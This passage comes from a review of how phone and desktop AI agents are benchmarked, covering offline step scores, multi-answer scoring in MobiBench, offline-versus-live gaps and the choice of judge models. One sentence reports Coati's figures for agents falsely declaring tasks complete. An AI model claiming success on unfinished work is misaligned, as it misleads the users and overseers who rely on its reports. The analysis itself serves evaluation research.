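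Magma-R1's larger lead on the corrected labels is harder to interpret. Leung and colleagues trained it on 2,400 samples that they selected from AndroidControl-Curated, while InfiGUI-R1 was trained on more than 31,000 samples with the original labels. Magma-R1's training labels therefore came from the same correction process as the test labels. The paper also doesn't describe keeping the 2,400 samples out of the test. Leung and colleagues conclude that a little good data can beat a lot of worse data. That may be true, but a fair comparison would need a test set that had not been used in training or gone through the same correction process.

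### Steps or whole tasks

Leung and colleagues define success rate as the share of tasks in which the agent gets every step right and reaches the intended final screen. *Learning with Challenges* repeats this definition. The published numbers look like step success rates instead.

GUI-R1-3B, for example, chose the right type of action in 57.2% of steps under point matching and had a success rate of 41.5%. If its errors were independent, it would choose the right type at every step of a five-step task only about 6% of the time. Completing 41.5% of whole tasks would require nearly all its errors to fall in the same tasks.

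GPT-4o's entry supports the same conclusion. Its three scores on the corrected hard set, including the 0.0% for Grounding, match those other papers list for the original AndroidControl-High, where the success rate is per step. Leung and colleagues probably copied this row rather than testing GPT-4o on the corrected set.

Qwen3-VL-235B's 76.5% is therefore best read as the share of steps it got right rather than the share of tasks it completed. That weakens the paper's conclusion that agents are much closer to practical use than earlier scores suggested. The model also scored lower on the easy set (74.5%), even though it receives a description of each step there, so the prompt or the scoring probably didn't suit it on that set.

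### Several right answers at every step

Im and colleagues released MobiBench in December 2025 to credit valid alternative actions throughout a task. It has 508 tasks in 66 apps, with 4,173 screenshots and an average of 2.95 valid actions per step.

Every task keeps one default path of recorded screens. At each step, the model passes if it chooses any action on the list of valid ones, and the program then shows it the next screen on the default path. A single invalid action fails the task. If $V_{i,t}$ is the set of valid actions at step $t$ of task $i$, and $a_{i,t}$ is the model's action, then

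$$\text{task success} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\prod_{t}\mathbf{1}\left[a_{i,t} \in V_{i,t}\right]$$

Ordinary single-answer scoring is the special case where each set contains only the recorded action.

In the alarm task, a list for the clock face could include both the 6 and the keyboard icon for typing the time in digits. A model that taps the keyboard icon would pass the step. Its next screenshot would show the clock face with the 6 selected, and its history would record a tap on the 6, because MobiBench always records the default action there.

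Im and colleagues took their tasks and default paths from three existing phone datasets and from snapshots of AndroidWorld. In pilot studies, annotators struggled to choose one default action among several good ones but were good at adding to a list and removing mistakes from it. So two language models, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote a first list of possible actions for every screen. Then 27 non-expert annotators added missing actions and deleted bad ones. Three people checked each step, and a majority vote settled the final list.

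The prompt for the two language models listed only clicking, typing, swiping, going back and finishing as possible actions, so the annotators had to supply any alternatives that use other actions, such as opening an app directly.

Im and colleagues calculate from the average of 2.95 valid actions that a single-answer test has up to a 66% chance of rejecting a valid action ($1 - 1/2.95$). The rate would be that high only if models chose among the valid actions at random. Models and annotators both tend to pick the most obvious button, so the real rate is probably much lower.

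### What happens to scores and rankings

Single-answer scoring lowered GPT-4.1's task success on MobiBench from 42.7% to 27.4%, and that of the smaller GPT-4.1 mini from 32.7% to 23.0%. GPT-4.1 stayed ahead, but its lead shrank by more than half. Im and colleagues report this comparison for only these two models, so it doesn't establish how often single-answer scoring would rank two models in the wrong order.

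The agent's setup made an even bigger difference than the extra answers. GPT-4.1 completed 4.7% of the tasks from raw screenshots alone and 42.7% when it also had the accessibility tree, numbered markers on the elements and a summary written after each step. GPT-5.1, a newer model, reached 44.3% at its highest reasoning setting.

Accepting alternative actions also doesn't correct for steps that a model fails because of its training. Im and colleagues tested four models with 7 billion parameters, then recalculated their scores without the steps that open an app or declare the task finished.

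| Model | All steps | Without opening and finishing |
|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 7.7% | 32.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 3.4% | 29.3% |
| UI-Genie-7B | 1.6% | 39.0% |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 0.0% | 36.2% |

UI-TARS-1.5-7B drops from first place to third when those two kinds of step are excluded. Im and colleagues suggest that the models were trained on too few of them, because each occurs only once in a task. A format mismatch could have the same effect, as it may have on the "open app" steps in *Don't Act Blindly*.

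### The 94.72% agreement with human judges

To test how realistic the scores are, Im and colleagues ran M3A, an agent powered by GPT-4.1, on 105 AndroidWorld tasks, using live apps and the stored screens three times each. Both AndroidWorld's own code and three people judged the live runs. The table groups the tasks by the average number of elements on their screens. Simple tasks have up to 25, moderate ones have 26 to 40, and complex ones have more than 40.

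| How success was judged | Simple (43 tasks) | Moderate (46) | Complex (16) | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live, by people | 46.5% | 24.4% | 17.4% | 32.3% |
| Live, by AndroidWorld's code | 44.6% | 23.2% | 14.6% | 30.6% |
| Stored screens, single answer | 20.9% | 6.5% | 29.2% | 16.2% |
| Stored screens, MobiBench | 41.9% | 21.7% | 47.9% | 34.0% |

Im and colleagues report 94.72% agreement between MobiBench and the human judges. This figure compares the two overall success rates:

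$$1 - \frac{|33.97 - 32.27|}{32.27} \approx 94.7\%$$

This formula doesn't measure how often MobiBench and the judges agreed on individual tasks. If MobiBench passed ten tasks that the agent failed live, and failed ten others that the agent completed, the formula would still give 100%.

Errors did partly cancel out in this way. On complex tasks, MobiBench gave the agent a success rate of 47.9%, while the human judges gave it 17.4%, a difference of about five successes in 16 tasks. On simple and moderate tasks, MobiBench counted about three successes too few. On tasks of medium length (5 to 11 steps), MobiBench gave the agent 41.7% and the judges gave it 31.5%, so the same formula gives only 68% agreement.

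MobiBench is still much closer to the overall live result than single-answer scoring, which missed about half of the agent's successes. This is good evidence that accounting for other valid actions matters, although it comes from one agent on one set of tasks. Researchers would need to compare many agents to show that MobiBench ranks them in the same order as a live test.

### Detours and wrong turns

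Im and colleagues attribute the high scores on complex tasks to the default paths, which tend to be short because annotators usually take the most direct route. If an agent starts browsing through menus instead of using the search bar, and that is a valid way to begin, MobiBench gives it credit and puts it back on the short path. On a live phone, the agent would have to navigate all the menus. Single-answer scoring also overrated the agent on complex tasks, at 29.2%, so the extra answers can't be the only cause.

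An action that makes sense only after a detour can't earn credit either. In the alarm task, a model that taps the keyboard icon never sees the screen where it would type the digits, so the test can't measure whether it would type the right time. MobiBench also can't test whether an agent notices a mistake and goes back, because the first invalid action ends the task.

AgentNetBench, a desktop benchmark from *OpenCUA* (2025), also lists several valid actions for each step. It has 100 recorded tasks with 1,208 steps, according to the *T2T Technical Report*. A model gets credit for stopping only if it stops at the right step.

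*ElderBench*'s graph of recorded routes can represent longer alternatives. *ElderBench* compares the text, layout and app information of the recorded screens to find the points where two routes meet. Covering every route this way would take a lot of work. Im and colleagues estimate that annotators would have to visit about 6,533 pages for the AndroidWorld tasks, compared with 991 for the default paths alone.

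Im and colleagues suggest recording some mistakes as well, so that a test could show whether an agent recovers from them. Chai and colleagues already let AMEX's annotators take wrong steps, because earlier training recordings rarely showed anyone going back. When such recordings are used as a test, the mistakes need to be labelled carefully, because a scoring program that treats every recorded action as correct gives the point only to an agent that repeats the annotator's mistake.

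## From step scores to finished tasks on a live device

A person who asks an agent to set an alarm wants the alarm to ring, and four correct steps out of five may leave no alarm at all. If an agent has the same chance $p$ of being right at every step, and the steps are independent, its chance of getting all $n$ steps of a task right is

$$P(\text{all } n \text{ steps right}) = p^n$$

Li and colleagues calculate that an agent with 99% accuracy per step would complete 95% of five-step tasks without a mistake. At 95% accuracy per step it would complete 77% of them, and at 90% it would complete 59%. For tasks of 15 steps, about the average in GUI Odyssey, the same step accuracies give 86%, 46% and 21%.

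Li and colleagues used this formula to estimate that a model would need 2 million recorded episodes to reach 95% success on five-step tasks in familiar apps, and 150 million in unfamiliar ones. They call the estimate conservative because it assumes that an agent never recovers from a mistake.

### Do steps really fail independently?

The formula works very well for a set of Chinese phone tasks in *UItron*. The test has 545 recorded steps from 109 tasks, an average of five per task. The third column below shows each model's step success rate raised to the fifth power.

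| Model | Step success rate | Predicted episode success | Measured offline episode success |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-7B | 75.1% | 23.9% | 22.4% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 77.4% | 27.8% | 29.3% |
| UI-TARS-72B | 80.5% | 33.8% | 32.8% |
| UItron-7B | 82.7% | 38.7% | 40.5% |
| UItron-72B | 84.1% | 42.1% | 47.4% |

The step scores differ by at most 9 points, but the episode scores differ by up to 25.

On AndroidControl, the fine-tuned PaLM 2S matched every step in 21.3% of five-step episodes but only 7.6% of six-step ones, with step accuracy between 64% and 71%. At that accuracy, one extra step should have lowered 21.3% only to about 14% or 15%. If steps were independent, the model would match every step in 11% to 18% of five-step episodes and 7% to 13% of six-step ones, so the five-step result is higher than expected. The two groups contain different tasks, and each is only part of a test set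 of 1,543 episodes, so some of the drop may be chance.

Because the model recognised only 38.6% of task endings, its offline episode success rate can't be much above 39%, even if it gets every other step right.

The assumption that steps are independent fails badly on GUI Odyssey's random split, where OdysseyAgent's episode success is 8.83%, far above the predicted 1%. This is partly because some types of task are much easier than others. Lu and colleagues report the Action Matching Score (AMS) and episode success for each of the six task types. The third column below shows the formula's prediction for each type, assuming all its episodes have 15.4 steps.

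| Task type | AMS | Predicted episode success | Measured episode success |
|---|---|---|---|
| General tools | 85.16 | 8.4% | 26.84% |
| Social sharing | 77.61 | 2.0% | 7.49% |
| Media and entertainment | 76.49 | 1.6% | 11.54% |
| Multi-app tasks | 74.83 | 1.2% | 4.37% |
| Information management | 68.53 | 0.3% | 1.88% |
| Web shopping | 62.87 | 0.1% | 0.84% |
| Plain average | 74.25 | 2.3% | 8.83% |

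Treating the types separately raises the prediction from 1% to 2.3%. Differences in episode length probably explain much of the remaining gap, because shortening an episode raises its predicted completion rate by more than lengthening it by the same amount lowers it. If half the episodes had 8 steps and half had 23, a model with 74.25% step accuracy would complete 9.2% of the short ones and 0.1% of the long ones. The average would be 4.7%, even though the average length would hardly change. Clustered errors probably also add to the gap.

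A higher step score can therefore go with lower episode success. Lu and colleagues trained OdysseyAgent separately on Android in the Wild and GUI Odyssey, with three passes through each. It scored 73.22 AMS with 17.06% episode success on Android in the Wild, and 79.79 AMS with 15.22% episode success on GUI Odyssey, where the tasks are longer.

### Offline episode success as a lower bound

Sager and colleagues treat offline success over whole episodes as a lower bound on live success. If a model matches the recording at every step, and a live phone responds as the annotator's phone did, the model will see the same screens, take the same actions and finish the task. It may also finish other tasks by routes that the offline test rejects, so its live success rate should be at least as high as its offline rate.

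This argument depends on the recorded actions being correct. In the Android in the Wild episode where the annotator declared a shopping search complete too early, a model that matched the recording would fail on a live phone. The argument also depends on the click rule being strict enough to reject taps on a neighbouring button.

The app must also be unchanged since the recording. If an update moved the alarm's plus button into a menu, the recorded steps would no longer work. The model may still find the button, but its offline success no longer guarantees that it will.

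Finally, the model has to stop when the task is done. Some tests on AndroidControl leave out the added "terminate" step, so a model can match the whole recording but, on a live phone, keep tapping until it switches the new alarm off. Including the step tests whether the model stops.

The lower bound can fail in practice. On the AndroidWorld tasks with the most crowded screens, Im and colleagues' agent succeeded more often on stored screens than live, even when only one answer was accepted. The bound also applies only to the recorded tasks, so an AndroidControl episode score is not a lower bound for AndroidWorld, which has different apps and goals.

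### What happens only on a live device

On a live device, an agent can recover from mistakes and take other routes, which raises its results, but other differences lower them. After a wrong tap, the agent may face a screen unlike any in its training recordings, which mostly show people who knew what they were doing. Permission requests, adverts and update notices can cover the button the agent needs to tap, while a recording includes a pop-up only if one appeared while the annotator was working. A screenshot can also be taken too soon, while the page is still loading.

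*Coati* (2026), which describes a phone agent tested on AndroidWorld, breaks down 32 failures. In 14 the agent stopped early with steps left, in 10 it ran out of steps after launching an app that appeared to it as a blank screen, and in 2 it left a slider short of its maximum. An offline test contains almost nothing like the blank screens. It can include early stopping, but a premature "finished" counts as only one wrong step and the next recorded screen still appears, whereas on a live phone it ends the task.

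An agent can also report success when the task isn't done, and the user would have to check the phone to find out. *Coati* reports false completion rates of 5.4% for its own agent, 7.5% for Midscene and 14.5% for FinalRun, two other phone agents.

### UItron's offline and live scores

*UItron*, from August 2025, is one of the few papers with offline and live results on closely related tasks. All three models tested both ways had higher success rates live. UI-TARS-1.5-7B scored 29.3% offline and 38.9% live, UItron-7B scored 40.5% and 44.4%, and UItron-72B scored 47.4% and 54.1%. The paper attributes the difference to the chance to recover from errors in live tests.

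That may be right, but the comparison has several problems. The live set has only 86 of the 109 offline tasks, because the team dropped those where automatic logins might fail. If the models had failed all 23 dropped tasks offline, they would have scored about 37%, 51% and 60% offline on the remaining 86, and two of the three would have done worse live. This is an extreme case, but it shows that the choice of tasks alone could produce the reported gains for both UItron models.

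The UItron models also differed between the two tests. According to the paper, all live tests used versions with an extra stage of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), while the offline tests used versions without it. Only UI-TARS-1.5-7B was the same model in both tests.

GPT-4o judged the live runs from their screenshots and actions, and it may have been too generous. *GUI-Libra* replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the judge for its website tests because GPT-4o had accepted some wrong results. Despite these problems, the three models ranked in the same order offline and live.

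### GUI-Libra's theorem

*GUI-Libra*, from February 2026, gives a mathematical condition under which a good offline score guarantees live success. It uses these quantities:

- $J$ is the agent's chance of completing a task live, within a limit of $H$ steps.
- $M_{\text{off}}$ is its offline step score, the chance that it picks the recorded action on a recorded screen.
- $\bar{\eta}$ is the chance that it picks a different action that would also work, averaged over the recorded screens.
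- $C$ measures how far live use departs from the recordings. It is the largest factor by which the agent, at any one step, meets some situation more often than the recordings contain it.

The theorem states that

$$J \ge 1 - H\,C\,\bigl(1 - M_{\text{off}} - \bar{\eta}\bigr)$$

The bracket is the chance of an invalid action on a recorded screen, since an action is either the recorded one, another valid one or invalid. Multiplying by $C$ gives an upper limit on that chance at any step of a live run. Multiplying by $H$ adds this limit over all the steps, which gives an upper limit on the chance that at least one action is invalid.

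The proof assumes that every recorded action is valid and that a task fails only if the agent takes at least one invalid action. Both assumptions can be false in practice, because recordings contain wrong labels and an app crash can end a task even if every action was valid.

The theorem also makes a stronger assumption, that the agent never reaches a situation missing from the recordings. A situation includes the instruction and the history as well as the screen. If the agent taps the Timer tab in the alarm task, it is immediately in a situation no annotator recorded, and the theorem no longer applies.

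Even for an agent that stays on the recorded path, the guarantee is weak. Suppose every task has five steps and the agent takes an invalid action on 2% of recorded screens. With $C = 1$, the theorem would guarantee 90% success. But the recordings mix all five steps together, so first steps make up only a fifth of them, while every live run starts with a first step. Because the history differs from one step to the next, $C$ is at least 5. The guarantee then falls to

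$$1 - 5 \times 5 \times 0.02 = 50\%$$

With 4% invalid actions, the guaranteed minimum success rate falls to zero. Actual success could be far higher, since the theorem sets only a minimum. For the same reason, a better offline score can raise that minimum without raising actual success.

The theorem is more useful for explaining why offline and live scores differ. One cause is $C$, the difference between live and recorded situations, and the other is $\bar{\eta}$, which a single-answer test can't measure. *GUI-Libra* gives an example with one decision and two versions of a model. If the decision came from the alarm task, the recorded action could be tapping the 6, the other valid action tapping the keyboard icon, and the invalid one tapping Cancel.

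| | Recorded action | Other valid action | Invalid action | Offline score | Live success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 20% | 70% | 10% | 20% | 90% |
| Second version | 40% | 10% | 50% | 40% | 50% |

The offline score doubles while live success falls by almost half. Training that rewards only the recorded action could contribute to this by teaching a model to avoid other actions that also work.

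### Measured relations between the scores

*GUI-Libra* also compares AndroidControl and AndroidWorld scores for versions of its 3-billion and 7-billion-parameter models saved during reinforcement learning. The linear correlation between the two scores was 0.76, out of a maximum of 1. It was 0.89 for training runs with KL regularization, a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting version, and 0.63 for runs without it. This fits the theorem, because a model that changes less should meet fewer unfamiliar situations.

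However, all these versions come from two similar models. The correlation is good evidence that an offline score can track one model's progress during training, but weaker evidence that it can rank models from different developers.

*GUI-Libra* reports both a live AndroidWorld score and a step score on 398 corrected AndroidControl steps with high-level instructions for 13 models. A straight line fitted to these pairs has an $R^2$ of about 0.75, so step scores account for about three-quarters of the variation in live success. Qu and colleagues found a weaker relation, with an $R^2$ of 0.48 for ordinary offline scores and 0.62 for their semi-online method. They used only six models, so one unusual model could change either figure a lot.

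Both papers contain pairs of models whose live results differ sharply from what their offline scores suggest.

| Paper | Model | Offline step score | AndroidWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 56.7% | 13.0% |
| Qu and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking | 54.5% | 52.0% |
| *GUI-Libra* | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 46.5% | 7.8% |
| *GUI-Libra* | GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 37.2% | 18.3% |
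| *GUI-Libra* | GUI-Libra-3B | 57.3% | 25.2% |
| *GUI-Libra* | GPT-4o with UGround | 57.0% | 42.6% |

In the first two pairs, the model with the lower offline score did better live. Both are "thinking" versions, trained to reason at length before answering. Reasoning may help more on a live phone, where the agent has to notice and correct its own mistakes. The standard offline test also leaves the model's earlier reasoning out of the history, which could lower such models' offline scores.

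GUI-Libra-3B and GPT-4o with UGround have almost the same offline score, but the latter's completion rate on live AndroidWorld tasks was 17 percentage points higher. GUI-Libra-3B's training data included AndroidControl recordings, so it could have learned the annotators' habits, which raise offline scores but help much less on live tasks.

Some reversals are too small to mean much. GUI-Libra-7B scored 59.3% offline and 29.6% live, while Qwen3-VL-32B scored 58.8% and 34.8%. GUI-Libra-7B led offline by two steps out of 398, and Qwen3-VL-32B led live by six tasks out of 115.

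Versions of a single model can also rank differently on the two scores. *GUI-Libra* compares three ways of training Qwen2.5-VL-3B on recordings, before any reinforcement learning. Ordinary training gave 45.7% offline, on high-level AndroidControl, and 5.2% live. Mixing in examples without written reasoning gave 45.5% and 11.3%. Doing that and also giving more weight to the action itself gave 44.5% and 13.0%. The version with the highest offline score did worst live, although the offline differences are too small to justify choosing one version over another.

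### Does better grounding make a better agent?

An agent that can't hit the right button won't finish many tasks, so if its clicks are very inaccurate, improving them should help. SeeClick compared several versions of its model saved during grounding training. As the ScreenSpot score rose, scores on three agent tests rose too. Two of these, Android in the Wild and Mind2Web (a set of recorded web tasks), are offline. The third, MiniWob, lets the agent act, but on simplified, artificial web pages.

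In 2024, Wu and colleagues ran GPT-4o as the planner on OSWorld, a live desktop benchmark, and changed only the grounding model, which locates the planner's targets on screen. The agent completed 34 of the 369 tasks (9.21%) with SeeClick and 54 (14.63%) with OS-Atlas-7B. *UItron* lists these two grounding models, also with GPT-4o as the planner, at 63.6% and 87.1% on ScreenSpot-V2. A gain of 23.5 points in grounding therefore came with a gain of 5.4 points in live success. Both live scores are now of historical interest only, but the comparison is clean because the planner stayed the same.

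*GUI-Libra* has results for the opposite experiment on AndroidWorld, with UGround always locating the targets and different models planning.

| Planner | AndroidWorld success with UGround |
|---|---|
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 20.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 37.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 40.9% |
| GPT-4o | 42.6% |
| GPT-5 | 48.7% |

The choice of planner changed the score by almost 28 points. GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking scored 18.3% when it located the targets itself, and adding UGround let it finish only three more tasks, so its main weakness was evidently in choosing what to do.

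Among models that are already good at grounding, the one with the higher grounding score can complete fewer tasks. *UItron* lists UI-TARS-7B at 91.6% on ScreenSpot-V2 and UI-TARS-72B at 90.3%. On OSWorld, the larger model leads with 22.7% to the smaller model's 18.7%.

Written reasoning can also improve one of the two skills and hurt the other. Without reasoning, one version of Qwen2.5-VL-3B in *GUI-Libra* scored 81.0% on ScreenSpot-V2 and 8.7% on AndroidWorld. With reasoning, the same model scored 76.2% and 13.0%. The live gain is only five tasks, but two fully trained versions also did worse live without reasoning.

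Extra grounding training may also lower a model's scores on other tests. In *GUI-Libra*, adding 20,000 grounding examples to the 40,000 steps used for reinforcement learning raised the 8-billion-parameter model's ScreenSpot-Pro score from 54.1% to 59.9% but lowered its high-level AndroidControl score from 65.6% to 61.7%. The 4-billion-parameter model gained 7.1 points on ScreenSpot-Pro and 1.5 on AndroidControl but lost 5.2 on recorded web tasks. The paper has no live results for these versions, so the effect on finished tasks is unknown.

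### Live scores in 2026

In June 2024, Li and colleagues wrote that recently reported live success rates ranged from 12% on desktop applications to 46% on mobile ones. Phone agents have since improved greatly. In November 2026, *Coati* reported an average of 86.5% on AndroidWorld and described this as within the range of other recent agents.

*PACT* (2026), from the same month, describes a training method that keeps an agent's correct plans and repairs the actions that don't fit them. The method's scores aren't the best on either benchmark the paper uses, and the strongest commercial models probably do much better on OSWorld.

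| Benchmark | Agent | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld (phone) | Coati | 86.5% |
| AndroidWorld (phone) | Artemis | 77.6% |
| AndroidWorld (phone) | PACT | 69.0% |
| AndroidWorld (phone) | FinalRun | 59.9% |
| AndroidWorld (phone) | Midscene | 59.1% |
| OSWorld (desktop) | PACT | 44.2% |
| Online-Mind2Web (live websites) | GPT-5 with UGround | 29.7% |
| Online-Mind2Web (live websites) | GUI-Libra-8B | 28.0% |
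| WebArena-Lite-v2 (copies of websites) | GUI-Libra-8B | 26.6% |

The web scores are from February 2026 and leave out newer commercial models, so they don't show that websites are harder than phones.

Much of Coati's lead comes from 42 tasks in apps where the agent has to enter or edit many values, such as recipes and expenses. Coati solved an average of 33.7 of them per run, compared with 29.3 for Artemis and 16.0 for Midscene. One wrong amount can make the agent fail such a task, while some offline rules would accept the same text as close enough.

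Live scores vary between runs even when nothing else changes. Coati scored 89.7%, 87.1% and 82.8% in its three runs, and solved the same 95 of the 116 tasks in all three. A difference of two or three points between single runs is therefore weak evidence that one agent is better.

The set-up affects the score even more. Qwen3-VL-8B completes 30.4% of AndroidWorld tasks in *GUI-Libra*, or 39.1% with an added module that summarises each step, while Qu and colleagues list it at 47.6%. *GUI-Libra* allows 20 steps per task and counts a success only if the agent also declares the task finished. An agent that sets an alarm correctly but keeps checking it until the steps run out would fail.

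When no program can check the result, the choice of judge can change a score by half or more. On Online-Mind2Web, GUI-Libra-8B completed 19.3% of the tasks according to OpenAI's o4-mini and 36.7% according to WebJudge-7B, a model built to judge web agents. The 28.0% in the table is the average of the two. The choice of judge can also affect the ranking: GUI-Libra-8B ties with Qwen3-VL-32B under o4-mini but leads it by 2.4 points under WebJudge-7B.

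### Mistakes that can't be undone

A step score weights every mistake equally. In a 15-step shopping task, an agent that scrolls too far and an agent that orders the wrong item both score 14 out of 15. On a live phone, the first agent can scroll back, but the second has already spent the user's money.

Ranking agents by step score can therefore put the worse one first. Suppose one agent makes two harmless wrong taps and another makes only one mistake, confirming the wrong purchase. The second agent has the higher step score, 93% against 87%, though few people would prefer it. Correcting for this would require labels for the steps that can't be undone, and AndroidControl's records have no field for them. GUI Odyssey's shopping tasks don't include a real purchase.

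Live success rates solve only part of the problem. On a live device, the first agent could recover and get full credit, while the second would fail. But if a live benchmark reports only the share of completed tasks, an agent that buys the wrong item gets the same zero as one that gives up before buying anything.
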